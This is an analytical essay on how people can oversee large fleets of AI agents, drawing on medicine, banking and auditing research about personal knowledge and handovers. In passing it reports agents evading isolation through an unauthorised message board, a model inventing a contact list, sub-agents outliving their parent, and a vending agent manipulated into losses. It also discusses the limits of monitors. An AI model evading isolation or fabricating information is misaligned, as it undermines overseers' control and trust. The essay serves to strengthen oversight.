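Some failures go unnoticed because no overseer's job includes them, and the simplest example is an agent without an owner. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Arrakis on thousands of agents at its customers. About 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. The 180-day figure is a better guide to how many are abandoned, because some agents run only once a quarter. About a quarter of the dormant agents would still start if they received an unverified request from outside the company. Arrakis has a commercial interest in the problem, and its customers may not be typical. But a monitor that reads sessions would not flag dormant agents, because they have no sessions to read.

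Arrakis's chief executive said that nobody removes an unused agent "because in most companies nobody owns it". An agent can also lose its owner when someone resigns. In *When an engineer quits, their AI workflows break*, a blog post for a company that sells software for agents, Dodds (2026) says that a departing engineer's agents often stop working or keep using that engineer's access keys. In the second case, the agents' new actions will appear in the logs as the work of someone who has left the company.

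An agent with several users can receive conflicting instructions. Suppose a branch manager tells the invoice agent to pay a supplier early, and the company's treasurer tells it to hold every payment until the due date. Whichever instruction the agent follows, the person who gave the other one will think it is malfunctioning. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, that developers train most language models to deal with one user at a time. The models therefore keep poor track of who may see what. In one study they cite, models summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it.

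Users may also want things the owner does not. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Employees persuaded it to give steep discounts, and it lost money. An improved version did much better at Anthropic, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

Errors that pass from one agent to another are harder to trace to anybody's mistake. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on accurately, but without a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. Someone overseeing only one of the agents would see either an accurate message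 or a sensible guess. A form with compulsory fields would have prevented the error by making the booking agent ask for the missing details.

Such failures are common. Reid and colleagues cite one study in which poor coordination between agents accounted for roughly a third of the failures in multi-agent systems, and another in which agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received from earlier agents.

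A false belief can also spread through shared files. In a public experiment in 2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while organising an event with three other agents. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. An overseer who watched only one of the searching agents would have seen it looking for a document the other agents had mentioned. Current models may be less easily misled, but they still have to rely on files they did not create.

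Agents may communicate even when nobody intended them to. Pogorelec reports an investigation by the evaluation group METR, published in August 2026, into about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated during a test. The agents found a way to use an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The average was fewer than 60 per agent, so anyone reading a single agent's record would have seen only a tiny part of the exchange.

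### Oversight saturation

Adding overseers would help with some of these failures, but only if they had time to look. Reid and colleagues call it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster than people can review them. Reviewers develop approval fatigue, which can continue for a long time before anything visibly fails, because they keep approving requests.

One reviewer working a 40-hour week would have about 29 seconds for each of the 5,000 weekly sessions that involve new suppliers or changed bank details. Spending two minutes on each would take just over four reviewers.

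Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. They also suggest planting known errors and comparing how many of them reviewers catch at their normal pace and with plenty of time. Reviewers should be able to stop an agent themselves, which would remove the two-day wait for the IT department. Reid and colleagues draw these measures from existing research and industry practice, and do not test them together. The workload limit may be the hardest to keep, because the company gives up some of the speed it bought the agents for.

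### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice unusual behaviour, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

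Like the logging duties, these belong to the postponed high-risk rules and probably won't cover an ordinary invoice agent. Where they apply, a finance director who cannot stop an agent would be a poor choice of overseer under Article 26. But neither article limits how many agents one person may oversee. A company could give a trained employee a stop button for each of 300 agents, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was effective oversight.

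*The CASE Framework* (2026) argues that one employee could not adequately oversee a fleet of agents without tools such as automated triage. As agents gain tools and grow in number, they can do a wider variety of things, but one person's capacity stays fixed. Without such help, a human in the loop is merely a "compliance artifact". Baum and colleagues add that models of oversight like the one behind Article 14 rely on identifiable moments when a person can step in, whereas an agent takes many small actions, each of which may look harmless. Reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, but reviewing only the overall pattern may reveal the harm too late.

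### Deciding in advance

One response is to move the overseer's judgement to before the agent acts. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose this as a way to extend what they call the human span of control:

1. The person legally responsible for an agent writes or approves rules about what it may do, such as a maximum payment and a list of permitted suppliers.
2. Software checks each covered action against the rules before it takes effect, and allows or refuses most of them without involving anybody.
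3. If the rules do not settle the matter, the software sends that action to the responsible person, together with a record of the agent's authority.
4. If too many actions reach that person, the software restricts what the agents may do or requires a second approver.

The limit in the last step applies both to each agent and to a whole group of agents, so agents cannot swamp the person with requests by copying themselves. An agent also cannot approve a request from a copy it created. Blycha and colleagues compare the responsible person to an investor who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The trades are still the investor's own decisions, even though a machine carries them out.

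How much work this saves depends on how many sessions the rules settle. If they settle 99% of the invoice company's 100,000 weekly sessions, one reviewer can handle the other 1,000 in about 33 hours. If they settle 95%, the company needs four reviewers. The rules can also settle a case wrongly. The $8,400 payment to Harlow Timber's supposed new account was within the limit and went to a permitted supplier, so nobody would have seen it unless a rule covered changes of bank details. Blycha and colleagues accept that written rules will leave things out and that their system cannot guarantee careful review of the cases people receive. It records who gave each approval, which makes a careless one easier to trace but could, on its own, make the crumple zone worse. Blycha and colleagues plan to test their system in simulations but have no results yet.

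Baum and colleagues propose a similar cycle, in which a person sets rules, lets the agent act, inspects the results and revises the rules. They hold that this person must answer for what the agent does, even when not at fault, because the person had the chance to take precautions. Answering means explaining and justifying what happened, which is a lighter burden than blame. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) goes further and favours strict liability (legal liability without proof of fault) for whoever configures an agent. Blycha and colleagues warn that this could discourage companies from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

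Giving responsibility to the person who sets the rules is fairer than blaming whoever was watching the screen. It works best for someone like the head of the research group, who writes the rules for her own correspondence and can recognise a bad result. At the large company, head office would write the rules but may never hear that a branch's small supplier needed its money early.

### Naming an owner for each agent

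Reid and colleagues recommend giving every agent its own identity and a named owner who is accountable for its setup and behaviour. That link can fail if several agents share an account, or if one agent serves many people and nobody records who asked for what. An agent may also start sub-agents that keep running after somebody shuts down the parent agent, so Reid and colleagues advise companies to pass the stop signal on to sub-agents and give them a time limit.

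Companies appear to have published little about how named ownership works in practice, but aviation offers a documented precedent. US regulations have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and "the final authority" over its operation, so it is clear who must answer for an accident. But Elish points out that software now does much of the flying, while the pilot's legal responsibility has stayed the same. An agent's owner could likewise be held responsible without having real control over the agent. Passi and Singh therefore advise organisations to assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

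Agents also need new owners when employees leave. Suppose 83 employees each own 12 of the invoice agents, and one in six of those employees leaves each year. About 166 agents a year, or roughly three a week, would then need a new owner. Unless every resignation includes a handover, the company's register will soon be out of date. The company could instead give authority to whoever is on duty, much as OpenAI expects the teams it alerts to pause an activity unless they can show that the alarm is false. Resignations would disrupt a rota less than individual ownership, but the person on duty would know less about each agent.

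### Why one person should not hold every role

It would be a mistake for a company to give all the roles back to one person. A bookkeeper who sets the task, watches the work and approves the payments could also invent a supplier, tell the agent to pay it and explain away the entry in the log. They know better than anyone which payments nobody else looks at. Bosses at the British bank Barings relied on Nick Leeson, who knew the business best and ran both the trading and the settlement of trades at its Singapore office. The bank collapsed in 1995 after he hid losses of more than £800 million.

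Separation of duties is the traditional safeguard. One person adds a supplier to the system, another approves payments, and a third compares the ledger with the bank statement. A thief then needs an accomplice, and someone other than the person who made an honest mistake has a chance to catch it. Similarly, when certain high-risk systems identify a person from biometric data, the AI Act generally requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Blycha and colleagues would also require separate approvals for designated types of action.

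Having one agent enter invoices and another pay them protects a company less than it appears to. If the same employee writes the instructions for both agents, that employee still controls the whole process. The agent that enters invoices may also ask the other to make a payment. Reid and colleagues explain that agents tend to treat such requests as authorised, so permissions that look separate can combine in practice. The two agents may also make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

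A company can reduce the risk of fraud without separating every role. A thief mainly needs the power to make payments or change bank details, so a second person should have to approve those actions. The power to stop an invoice agent is much less useful to a thief, so the company could give it to the branch, the reviewers and the IT department. Some stops would be false alarms, but if every branch needlessly stopped its agent for one working day a year, the company would lose only about 0.4% of its agents' working time. Agents that check other agents are an exception, because a thief could gain a lot by switching one off.

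## What medicine, banking and auditing learned about personal knowledge

Requiring a second person to approve payments makes fraud harder, but that person may never have dealt with the supplier. Hospitals, banks and audit firms have long faced a similar trade-off between someone who knows the case and someone who sees it for the first time. Researchers in those fields have counted deaths, defaults and corrected accounts, but that kind of evidence is still missing for agents.

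### Family doctors in Norway

Since 2001, people in Norway have been able to choose a regular general practitioner (GP), who treats them and decides whether they need a specialist. Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues (2021), in *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality*, used national registers to study 4.55 million patients and 4,708 GPs. They compared patients' outcomes during 2018 by how long each patient had had the same GP at the start of that year. After statistical adjustment, patients who had had the same GP for more than 15 years had 25% lower odds of dying than those who had had the same GP for one year. They also had 28% lower odds of an emergency hospital admission and 30% lower odds of using out-of-hours services.

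Missing records are unlikely to explain the difference. Doctors in the same practice share electronic records, and a patient's record usually moves with them to a new GP. If knowing a patient for a long time really saves lives, it must give doctors something they don't get from the file, or make patients more willing to tell them things.

But people who keep a doctor for 15 years may also differ from other people in ways that affect their health. This problem, called confounding, is severe here:

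| Time with the same GP | Patients' average age | Odds of death, unadjusted | Odds of death, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2–3 years | 36.6 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| 4–5 years | 38.2 | 1.34 | 0.90 |
| 6–10 years | 39.8 | 1.60 | 0.85 |
| 11–15 years | 38.9 | 1.66 | 0.81 |
| More than 15 years | 56.3 | 4.03 | 0.75 |

Before adjustment, the longest-standing patients had 4.03 times the odds of dying, presumably in large part because they were 21 years older on average. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, country of birth, serious illness, number of consultations, how rural the area was and features of the doctor. Together these adjustments reduced the ratio by a factor of more than five. If the right factor had been four, the advantage would have disappeared. The measure of illness also leaves out psychiatric conditions and relies on diagnoses from hospitals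 and specialists.

The choice of patients may also have biased the results in favour of long relationships. The researchers excluded about 748,000 people who changed GP during 2018. Someone who died in February had little time to change, so this mostly removed people who survived. People who have just changed doctors may well be more likely to change again, in which case the exclusion removed a larger share of survivors from new relationships. If, hypothetically, 25% of patients in new relationships changed GP that year but only 8% of those in long ones did, the long-standing patients would look about 18% less likely to die even if both groups had the same risk.

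Sandvik and colleagues argue that the steady fall in deaths as relationships lengthen indicates a causal effect. This pattern is only modest evidence, because it would also appear if people with healthier or more settled lives kept their doctors longer. A later study, *Continuity of care in general practice in Norway*, adds that years on a doctor's list are an imperfect measure of the relationship, since patients also see other doctors. Hetlevik, Holmås and Monstad (2021) argue in *Continuity of care, measurement and association with hospital admission and mortality* that the usual alternative, the share of a patient's visits that go to one GP, may overestimate the benefits. One reason could be that people often see more doctors as they become seriously ill.

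Naming a responsible person may achieve little by itself. In 2014 England introduced named GPs for patients aged 75 and over. According to Sandvik and colleagues, an evaluation of 139 practices after two years found that patients saw the same doctor no more consistently than before, and emergency admissions did not fall. A company that names an owner for each agent could see the same result if the owners don't spend time with their agents.

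### Handovers in hospitals

Hospitals cannot keep the same doctor beside a patient day and night. American hospitals also limit trainee doctors (residents) to 80 hours a week. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* reports that handovers have become more frequent since that limit came in. Patients are less likely to have an exhausted doctor, but the extra handovers make it more likely that their doctor has just met them.

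I-PASS is a method for making these handovers more reliable. Its name stands for five things that a handover should include, and each has a counterpart for the invoice agent:

| Element | In a hospital | For a new operator of the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How closely the agent needs watching this week |
| Patient summary | The patient's history and treatment | What the agent does and which instructions are in force |
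| Action list | Tests and treatments still to do | Payments on hold and questions awaiting an answer |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What may go wrong and what to do then | "If Harlow Timber sends new bank details, ring the owner on the old number" |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points | The new operator explains how they would handle a combined file |

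An audit log could supply much of the second and third rows. It would rarely contain the fourth, because it records what has happened and not what worries the operator. The last row gives the outgoing person a chance to notice what they forgot to mention.

In the best-known test, published in 2014, Starmer and colleagues introduced the I-PASS handoff method in nine residency programmes in the United States and Canada. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%. But the researchers compared each programme with its own past, so other changes during the study may have contributed.

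The trial also doesn't show how much of the outgoing doctor's knowledge a good handover preserves, because it compared good handovers with ordinary ones rather than with cases where the doctor stayed. The doctors had typically known their patients for only days, so the results are more relevant to a bookkeeper going on holiday than to one retiring after ten years.

Getting people to keep using the method is a common problem. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handovers and found that eight of nine targeted elements were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and complications did not change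 significantly. Some of those complications are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, a company that scores its handover notes should also check whether better notes lead to fewer wrong payments. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* reports that the benefits are clearest for residents, and that whether the method lasts among more experienced doctors needs further study.

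### Judgements that lose weight with distance

In banks, researchers can examine both what the person who knows the case wrote down and what somebody else did with it. Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, studied the files of all 424 large corporate borrowers of a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. A loan officer recorded objective information about each company, such as profits and debts from audited accounts. The officer also visited the company and graded it from one to seven on things like how professional its managers were.

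The bank had five levels of approval. Its written rules fixed the level for each application before the officer began collecting information, so officers could not choose who would decide. The researchers estimated how much each kind of information affected the amount of credit:

log of credit = a + b₁H + b₂S + M × (c₀ + c₁H + c₂S).

H is the objective score and S the subjective one, both measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the scores vary. M is one if someone at the third level or above made the decision, and zero otherwise. If subjective judgements count for less as they pass up the hierarchy, c₂ should be negative, and c₁ should be positive because the senior manager relies more on the accounts.

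The estimates were about 0.8 for c₁ and −0.7 for c₂. If one company's objective score was a tenth of a standard deviation higher than another's, its advantage in credit was about 8 percentage points larger when senior managers decided. For the same difference in subjective scores, the advantage was about 7 points smaller. The pattern held among companies that the same officer had assessed, so it wasn't simply that better officers handled the local decisions.

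Distance seems to have mattered more than rank. Managers at the second level always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, and they used the officer's judgements much as the officer would have. Of the 54 approvals at the third level, 17 came from managers in the officer's branch and 37 from managers elsewhere. The managers elsewhere gave the officer's judgements much less weight, although the sample is small. Senior managers also gave more weight to the judgements of officers with at least seven years at the bank, perhaps because the managers had learned how to interpret them.

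These results suggest that a branch employee's remark that an agent "seems off" may be useful to a reviewer who knows that employee. But Liberti and Mian do not show that distant managers made worse decisions. They found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits, though Argentina's 2001 economic crisis made both hard to interpret, and they had no data on rejected applicants. Senior managers may have been right to discount grades they could not check, or officers may have put less effort into grades for someone else to use, as Stein's theory of soft information predicts.

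*Making Sense of Soft Information*, a study of a credit union, found that loans were less likely to go bad when officers had more soft information about the borrower. Lenders can also use scores without giving up soft information. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* describes a randomised trial at a bank that relied on soft information when lending to small businesses. Credit scores made its loan committees more productive and its lending more profitable, and left managers with less to do in approving loans. Committee members worked harder even when they were only expecting a score. A monitor's score for each agent might similarly encourage operators to use what they already know, at least if the score doesn't replace their judgement.

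### When the loan officer leaves

*Do Relationships Matter?* (Drexler and Schoar, 2014) studied what happens when a loan officer who knows the clients is suddenly absent. It followed 187,000 small-business clients and 480 loan officers at the Chilean bank BancoEstado from 2006 to 2008. The average officer had 339 active clients. Each branch assigned new clients to whichever officer was free, so officers did not choose their clients.

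| Why the officer was away | Officers | Chance of a new loan that month (usually 6.0%) | Chance of a first missed payment (usually 4.0%) | Default among clients over 60 days late (usually 33.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 32 | −1.19 points | +0.95 points | No clear change |
| Maternity leave | 33 | −1.03 points | +0.76 points | +8.54 points |
| Dismissal | 26 | −1.77 points | +0.92 points | +12.28 points |
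| Resignation | 15 | −0.67 points (borderline) | +1.16 points | No clear change |

When a loan officer fell ill, their clients were about a fifth less likely to get a new loan in a given month. They were also more likely to borrow from another bank, which suggests that many were still creditworthy. The effect was greatest for small borrowers and those with low credit scores, whose bank records contained the least evidence in their favour.

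When a replacement officer took over, the lender probably lost some of the regular officer's knowledge of why clients had paid late. Officers covering sick leave and maternity leave gave fewer new loans to clients who had recently fallen behind on payments, but treated clients already in default much as the regular officer had. Any officer would see a default as bad news, but a late payment may mean that a business is failing or only that one of its customers paid late.

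Drexler and Schoar conclude that the damage is smaller when the departing officer has both the time and a reason to brief a successor. Officers who resigned usually gave a few weeks' notice and wanted to keep a good name in a small industry, while those who fell ill had no such chance to prepare. This is plausible, but only 15 officers resigned. New loans fell by 0.52 points less after resignations than after illness, which is within the margin of error, and missed payments rose at least as much after resignations. The comparison supports planning handovers but doesn't show how much they help.

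Clients also caused part of the damage. They applied for fewer loans and paid late more often when their officer was away, which the researchers attribute partly to weaker loyalty. An invoice agent has no comparable loyalty to its operator and no reason to process invoices less carefully when the bookkeeper is ill. The study may therefore overstate what a company loses when somebody else takes over an agent.

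A small team may also be able to maintain a relationship. Schoar's *The Personal Side of Relationship Banking in India* reports a randomised experiment with small-business borrowers at India's largest commercial bank. Borrowers the bank called regularly repaid much better, whether the calls came from one assigned manager or from a randomly chosen member of a small team. This is an argument for giving a group of agents to two or three people who all work with them regularly, so that one resignation doesn't remove everyone who knows them.

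### Officers who kept bad news to themselves

Someone who knows a case well may also have a reason to hide what they know. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied 100 loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina and 1,248 small and medium-sized companies that borrowed from it. The officers recommended how much to lend and also rated each company's risk every month, from one (safest) to five, so bad news about a borrower reflected badly on the officer who had recommended the loan.

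The bank advised moving each company to a new officer after three years. During the first two years of a relationship, officers' ratings became more optimistic than those of other banks and less useful for predicting default. After allowing for other banks' ratings, companies rated two were no more likely to default than those rated one by the end of the second year, but 28 percentage points more likely by the end of the third, when a change of officer was imminent.

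The prospect of a successor was enough to improve the ratings, because they also improved in relationships where the expected change of officer did not happen that year. The officers had not suddenly learned more about their borrowers. Computer-generated ratings, which officers could not influence, showed no such pattern.

A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why a successor makes honesty more attractive. Suppose half the officers are skilled. Skilled officers' loans turn out well 80% of the time and unskilled officers' loans 20%. If a loan is in trouble, a skilled officer has a 75% chance of noticing and an unskilled one 25%. The bank takes silence to mean the officer noticed nothing.

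1. An officer who reports trouble looks worse for having made a bad loan but better for having spotted it. The bank puts the chance that they are skilled at 43%.
2. If nobody else will look at the loan, an officer who stays silent keeps a 52% chance of being skilled in the bank's eyes. Silence is the better choice.
3. If a successor is coming, there is an even chance that they will find the trouble. The first officer then seems to have made a bad loan and missed the signs, and the bank's estimate falls to 8%.
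4. If the successor finds nothing, the estimate rises to 62%. The average of the two outcomes is 35%, which is worse than the 43% for owning up.

The officers' careers were consistent with this account. Officers who downgraded a company in the third year later managed 15% fewer companies, but the harm to their careers was two to four times greater if a successor exposed the problem. Rotation had no effect on the ratings given by the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably secure. The distortion was strongest among officers who had arranged the most lending.

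The findings come from one bank and one rule, so they don't show whether three years is the right interval. A shorter interval would leave officers less time to learn about each borrower and less reason to do so.

An operator can be in a similar position. If the bookkeeper wrote the instruction that made the agent pay some suppliers twice, reporting the fault means admitting their own mistake. They would have more reason to report it if a colleague were about to take over the agent and would probably find the fault.

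### Why auditors have to move on

Auditors check a company's accounts for its shareholders, but the company pays their fees. Professional codes of ethics treat long acquaintance with a client as a threat to independence. An auditor who has worked with the same managers for ten years may accept their explanations too readily. An auditor who questions an old accounting method may also have to explain why they approved it the year before.

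Many countries limit how long one audit partner, the senior auditor in charge, can keep the same client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited lead partners to five years on the audit of a listed American company. China's five-year limit took effect in 2004, and partners may return after a two-year break. EU law requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change the audit firm itself, normally after ten years. Changing only the partner loses less knowledge than changing the firm, because the new partner has the firm's working papers and often some of the same staff.

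*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) tested the Chinese rule using data on audit adjustments, the corrections auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Adjustments were significantly more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The increase before the handover resembles the behaviour of the Argentine loan officers, who became more candid as a successor approached. But more adjustments don't prove that audits improved, because the draft accounts may have contained more errors or a new partner may have insisted on changes that made little difference.

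Other results depend on local conditions. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) studied 273 listed Chinese companies from 2004 to 2011. Audit quality improved in the three years after a change of partner, mostly in provinces with less developed legal systems and many competing audit firms. It did not improve where legal institutions were stronger. Rotation may add little where auditors already have good reason to fear the consequences of a bad audit.

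A new audit partner may not be independent of the previous one. CUHK Business School describes research that casts doubt on whether rotation works in China when the outgoing and incoming auditors have close connections. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* finds that partners who return after the break also tend to treat their former clients more favourably. A company that rotates operators could have the same problem if two colleagues regularly swap agents and neither wants to embarrass the other.

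### When knowing the case helps

The banking studies suggest that personal knowledge helps people interpret ambiguous signs but does harm when they have a reason to overlook bad ones. The Chilean officers' knowledge seems to have been more useful with clients who were a little late than with those in default. Officers whom the same bank dismissed had been giving new loans to clients in default, and their successors gave fewer of these loans. Approvals also fell most for the dismissed officers' longest-standing clients. The researchers suspect that the dismissed officers had been renewing loans to hide earlier mistakes.

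The evidence that long acquaintance improves judgement is weaker than the evidence that it can distort reporting. The Norwegian study is consistent with a benefit, but its adjustments may not have removed all the confounding. In Argentina, outgoing officers' ratings around a handover predicted default no better than their successors' ratings did. The successors may have learned from their predecessors' last, more honest ratings, but the result still gives little support to the idea that only someone with years of experience can judge a borrower.

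The Argentine officers also show that employees can have knowledge their organisation needs and not pass it on. Replacing the officers with strangers would have removed the reason to hide bad news, but the bank would also have lost much of what they knew about the borrowers. The bank did better by letting them stay for three years and making it likely that someone else would then look at the same borrowers.

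### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

A company can record nearly everything an agent reads and does, while a GP's notes cover only a few short meetings a year. The banking and medical studies may therefore overstate how much knowledge of an agent's behaviour is lost when its operator leaves. They are probably a better guide to the loss of what the operator knows about people. For example, the bookkeeper knows that Harlow Timber's owner always phones about money, much as a loan officer knows a borrower.

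An operator can also get to know an agent much faster than a doctor gets to know a patient. Sandvik and colleagues cite a survey in which Norwegian GPs said it took at least one year, and often five, to gain extensive knowledge of a patient. Patients in the longest relationships saw their GPs about three times a year, or roughly 46 times in 15 years. The bookkeeper's agent runs that many sessions in a little over two working days. A doctor learns far more from a consultation than an operator does from an invoice, but months of daily work with an agent may be enough to learn its common habits.

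The agent can change faster, too. Patients age and borrowers' businesses decline, but most of what the doctor or loan officer knows usually stays true. A new model can make an operator's list of likely errors obsolete overnight. If operators need three months to learn an agent's habits and the company changes the model every six, they will know the current version well for only half the time. None of the medical, banking or auditing studies involved anything comparable.

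Copying agents lets operators share the kind of knowledge that a doctor or loan officer could use only once. An error in one invoice agent may well appear in the other 999, whereas what a GP learns about one patient's symptoms may be little help with the next patient. Copies also make handovers easier to practise than in a hospital, which cannot replay a patient's illness for the incoming doctor. A new operator could run last month's invoices through a copy that cannot move money, decide which results to question, and compare their answers with the previous operator's.

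Finally, an operator's reasons for overlooking mistakes differ from a lender's or an auditor's. Loan officers looked better when their borrowers seemed sound, and audit firms want to keep their clients. A bookkeeper who deals with unpaid suppliers has good reason to want an accurate picture of the agent's work. That could change if the company pays a bonus for the number of invoices processed, or if the bookkeeper persuaded their boss to buy the agent. An operator who resents the agent, or fears losing their job to it, may instead exaggerate its faults, which the lenders and auditors in these studies had no obvious reason to do.

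## Whether familiarity can be replaced

The Argentine bank relied on people who knew its borrowers, even with its rotation rule. A company with 1,000 agents may hope to rely on samples, monitors and logs instead. Whether these can replace familiarity depends partly on what "replace" means.

### Three meanings of "replaceable"

Familiarity can be replaced *like for like* if another method catches the same failures. When the invoice agent paid Harlow Timber's supposed new account, the bookkeeper noticed that the last four digits were wrong. Software that holds every payment to a changed account until someone phones the supplier would stop the same fraud, even if nobody at the company recognised the account number.

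Familiarity is replaceable *on balance* if other methods catch different failures but prevent at least as much harm in total. Suppose 1,000 operators would prevent $30,000 of local mistakes a week but overlook a fault in the shared model that costs $40,000 a week. A central monitor that caught the fault but missed the local mistakes would save the company $10,000 more a week.

A replacement may also be *dependent*, meaning it works only while some people still have first-hand knowledge. A monitor that learned from a bookkeeper's corrections could keep working well for a year after the bookkeeper left, but once suppliers changed their habits, nobody would be able to correct the monitor. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), on AI in cybersecurity, describes this dependence in systems that look for employees misusing their access. Each person's normal behaviour shifts over time, so analysts who understand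 the organisation have to keep adjusting the system's model of that behaviour.

A dependent replacement is easy to mistake for a like-for-like one, since both catch the same failures at first.

### The argument that something is lost

The argument that a large fleet loses something irreplaceable has four premises:

1. Catching some failures requires knowing an agent's baseline and what its operator wants but has not written down.
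2. People get this knowledge through repeated contact with the agent.
3. Contact with each agent falls as the fleet grows.
4. Samples, monitors and logs do not carry this knowledge.

The overseers of a large fleet will therefore miss some failures that an operator familiar with the agent would have caught. Central monitoring can't replace everything that familiarity provides, but a company could accept this argument and still prefer central monitoring because it prevents more harm overall.

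### Failures that only an insider would recognise

An overseer can find many failures without knowing the agent. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a check that recalculates the total an agent reports from the tool results it received. The check caught 60% of failed runs and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy ones. Adding a test of whether the agent had made every required tool call raised the share caught to 96%. On the same runs, a monitor that had learned the agent's normal behaviour caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of healthy runs.

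But these tasks had answers that software could calculate. Dubey found that when a wrong value looks plausible, a monitor needs an outside reference to recognise it. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a mathematical limit on what any monitor can do without one. The limit applies to balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad sessions a monitor blocks and the share of good sessions it lets through. Guessing scores 50%. A monitor that reads the record of only one session can score at most

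½ + ½ × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the records of good and bad sessions differ. TV is 0 if the two kinds of record look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap.

Suppose agents at two branches each pay a small supplier on the due date. One bookkeeper wanted this, but the other wanted the supplier paid early. Both payments leave the same kind of record, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two cases is 0, and a monitor that sees only the record can do no better than guess whether the payment was what the bookkeeper wanted. A more capable model would not help, because only the second bookkeeper knows about the preference for early payment.

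So the premise is true of some failures, but the argument doesn't show how many. A company could estimate this before it removed its operators. For a month, the operators could note every error they corrected, and skilled strangers could then look for the same errors in the logs. If the strangers found 95 out of 100, familiarity would matter only to the extent that the other five were harmful.

### What operators could write down

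Operators get to know an agent through repeated contact, but a successor may not need the same contact if the operator writes down what they learned. Standing instructions cover the situations the operator foresaw. Handover notes add what a departing operator thinks a successor will need. Corrections may be the most revealing, because they show what the operator objected to in practice, including things they had never thought to forbid.

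If the bookkeeper has moved one supplier's payment forward eleven times, for example, the agent's records show a preference that isn't in its instructions. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents infer users' priorities from past conversations and behaviour, as well as from fixed instructions.

A correction is more useful with a reason. An agent that sees only the early payments might decide to pay every small supplier early. A note such as "the owner is often short of cash, ask me again in January" would prevent that and keep the exception from becoming permanent. Explaining five corrections a week, at a minute each, would take the bookkeeper about four hours a year.

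Corrections exist only where the operator noticed something, so a careless operator leaves few of them, and a mistaken one teaches the agent the wrong thing. The agent may also ignore the corrections it has stored. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes coding agents that retrieve the relevant memo and then fail to act on it. Its remedy compares each user prompt with short texts that describe wanted and unwanted behaviour, and adds the result to the agent's input. Somebody has to write and update those texts.

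All of this written knowledge came from people's contact with the agent. Many people can then use what one person learned, so a company doesn't need everybody to have first-hand experience. But if it removes all the operators, nobody corrects the files, and they keep describing the agents, suppliers and preferences of the year the operators left. Written knowledge is therefore a good replacement for much of what an operator knows, but only while some operators remain to correct it. It also leaves out what Polanyi called tacit knowledge, such as a feeling that a list of payments looks wrong.

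### A thousand copies of one model

People have less contact with each agent as a fleet grows, but this matters only to the extent that the agents differ. The company might start all 1,000 invoice agents on the same morning, as copies of one model with the same instructions, permissions and kind of work, and with no memory yet.

Growth makes familiarity easier to acquire when all the agents in a fleet are identical. In a fleet of 1,000 identical agents, a bookkeeper who reads one agent's 100 sessions in the first week learns just as much about the other 999. A full-time reviewer who reads 1,200 sessions from randomly chosen agents gets to know every agent better than the bookkeeper knows theirs.

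The copies then begin to diverge. The company first allows a few agents to make larger payments. Their habits stay the same, so the reviewer still knows what mistakes to expect, but now also has to know which agents' mistakes could cause a serious loss. Then one branch starts sending its agent handwritten delivery notes, and that agent makes errors the reviewer has never seen, although any other copy would probably make them with the same paperwork. Finally, the company turns on memory. Each agent saves notes about its own suppliers, and after six months and 2,600 sessions no two agents have the same notes.

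Memory can make identical agents behave differently. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), the simulated agents all ran on one model and started in the same state without memories, so any individuality came from their later memories and encounters.

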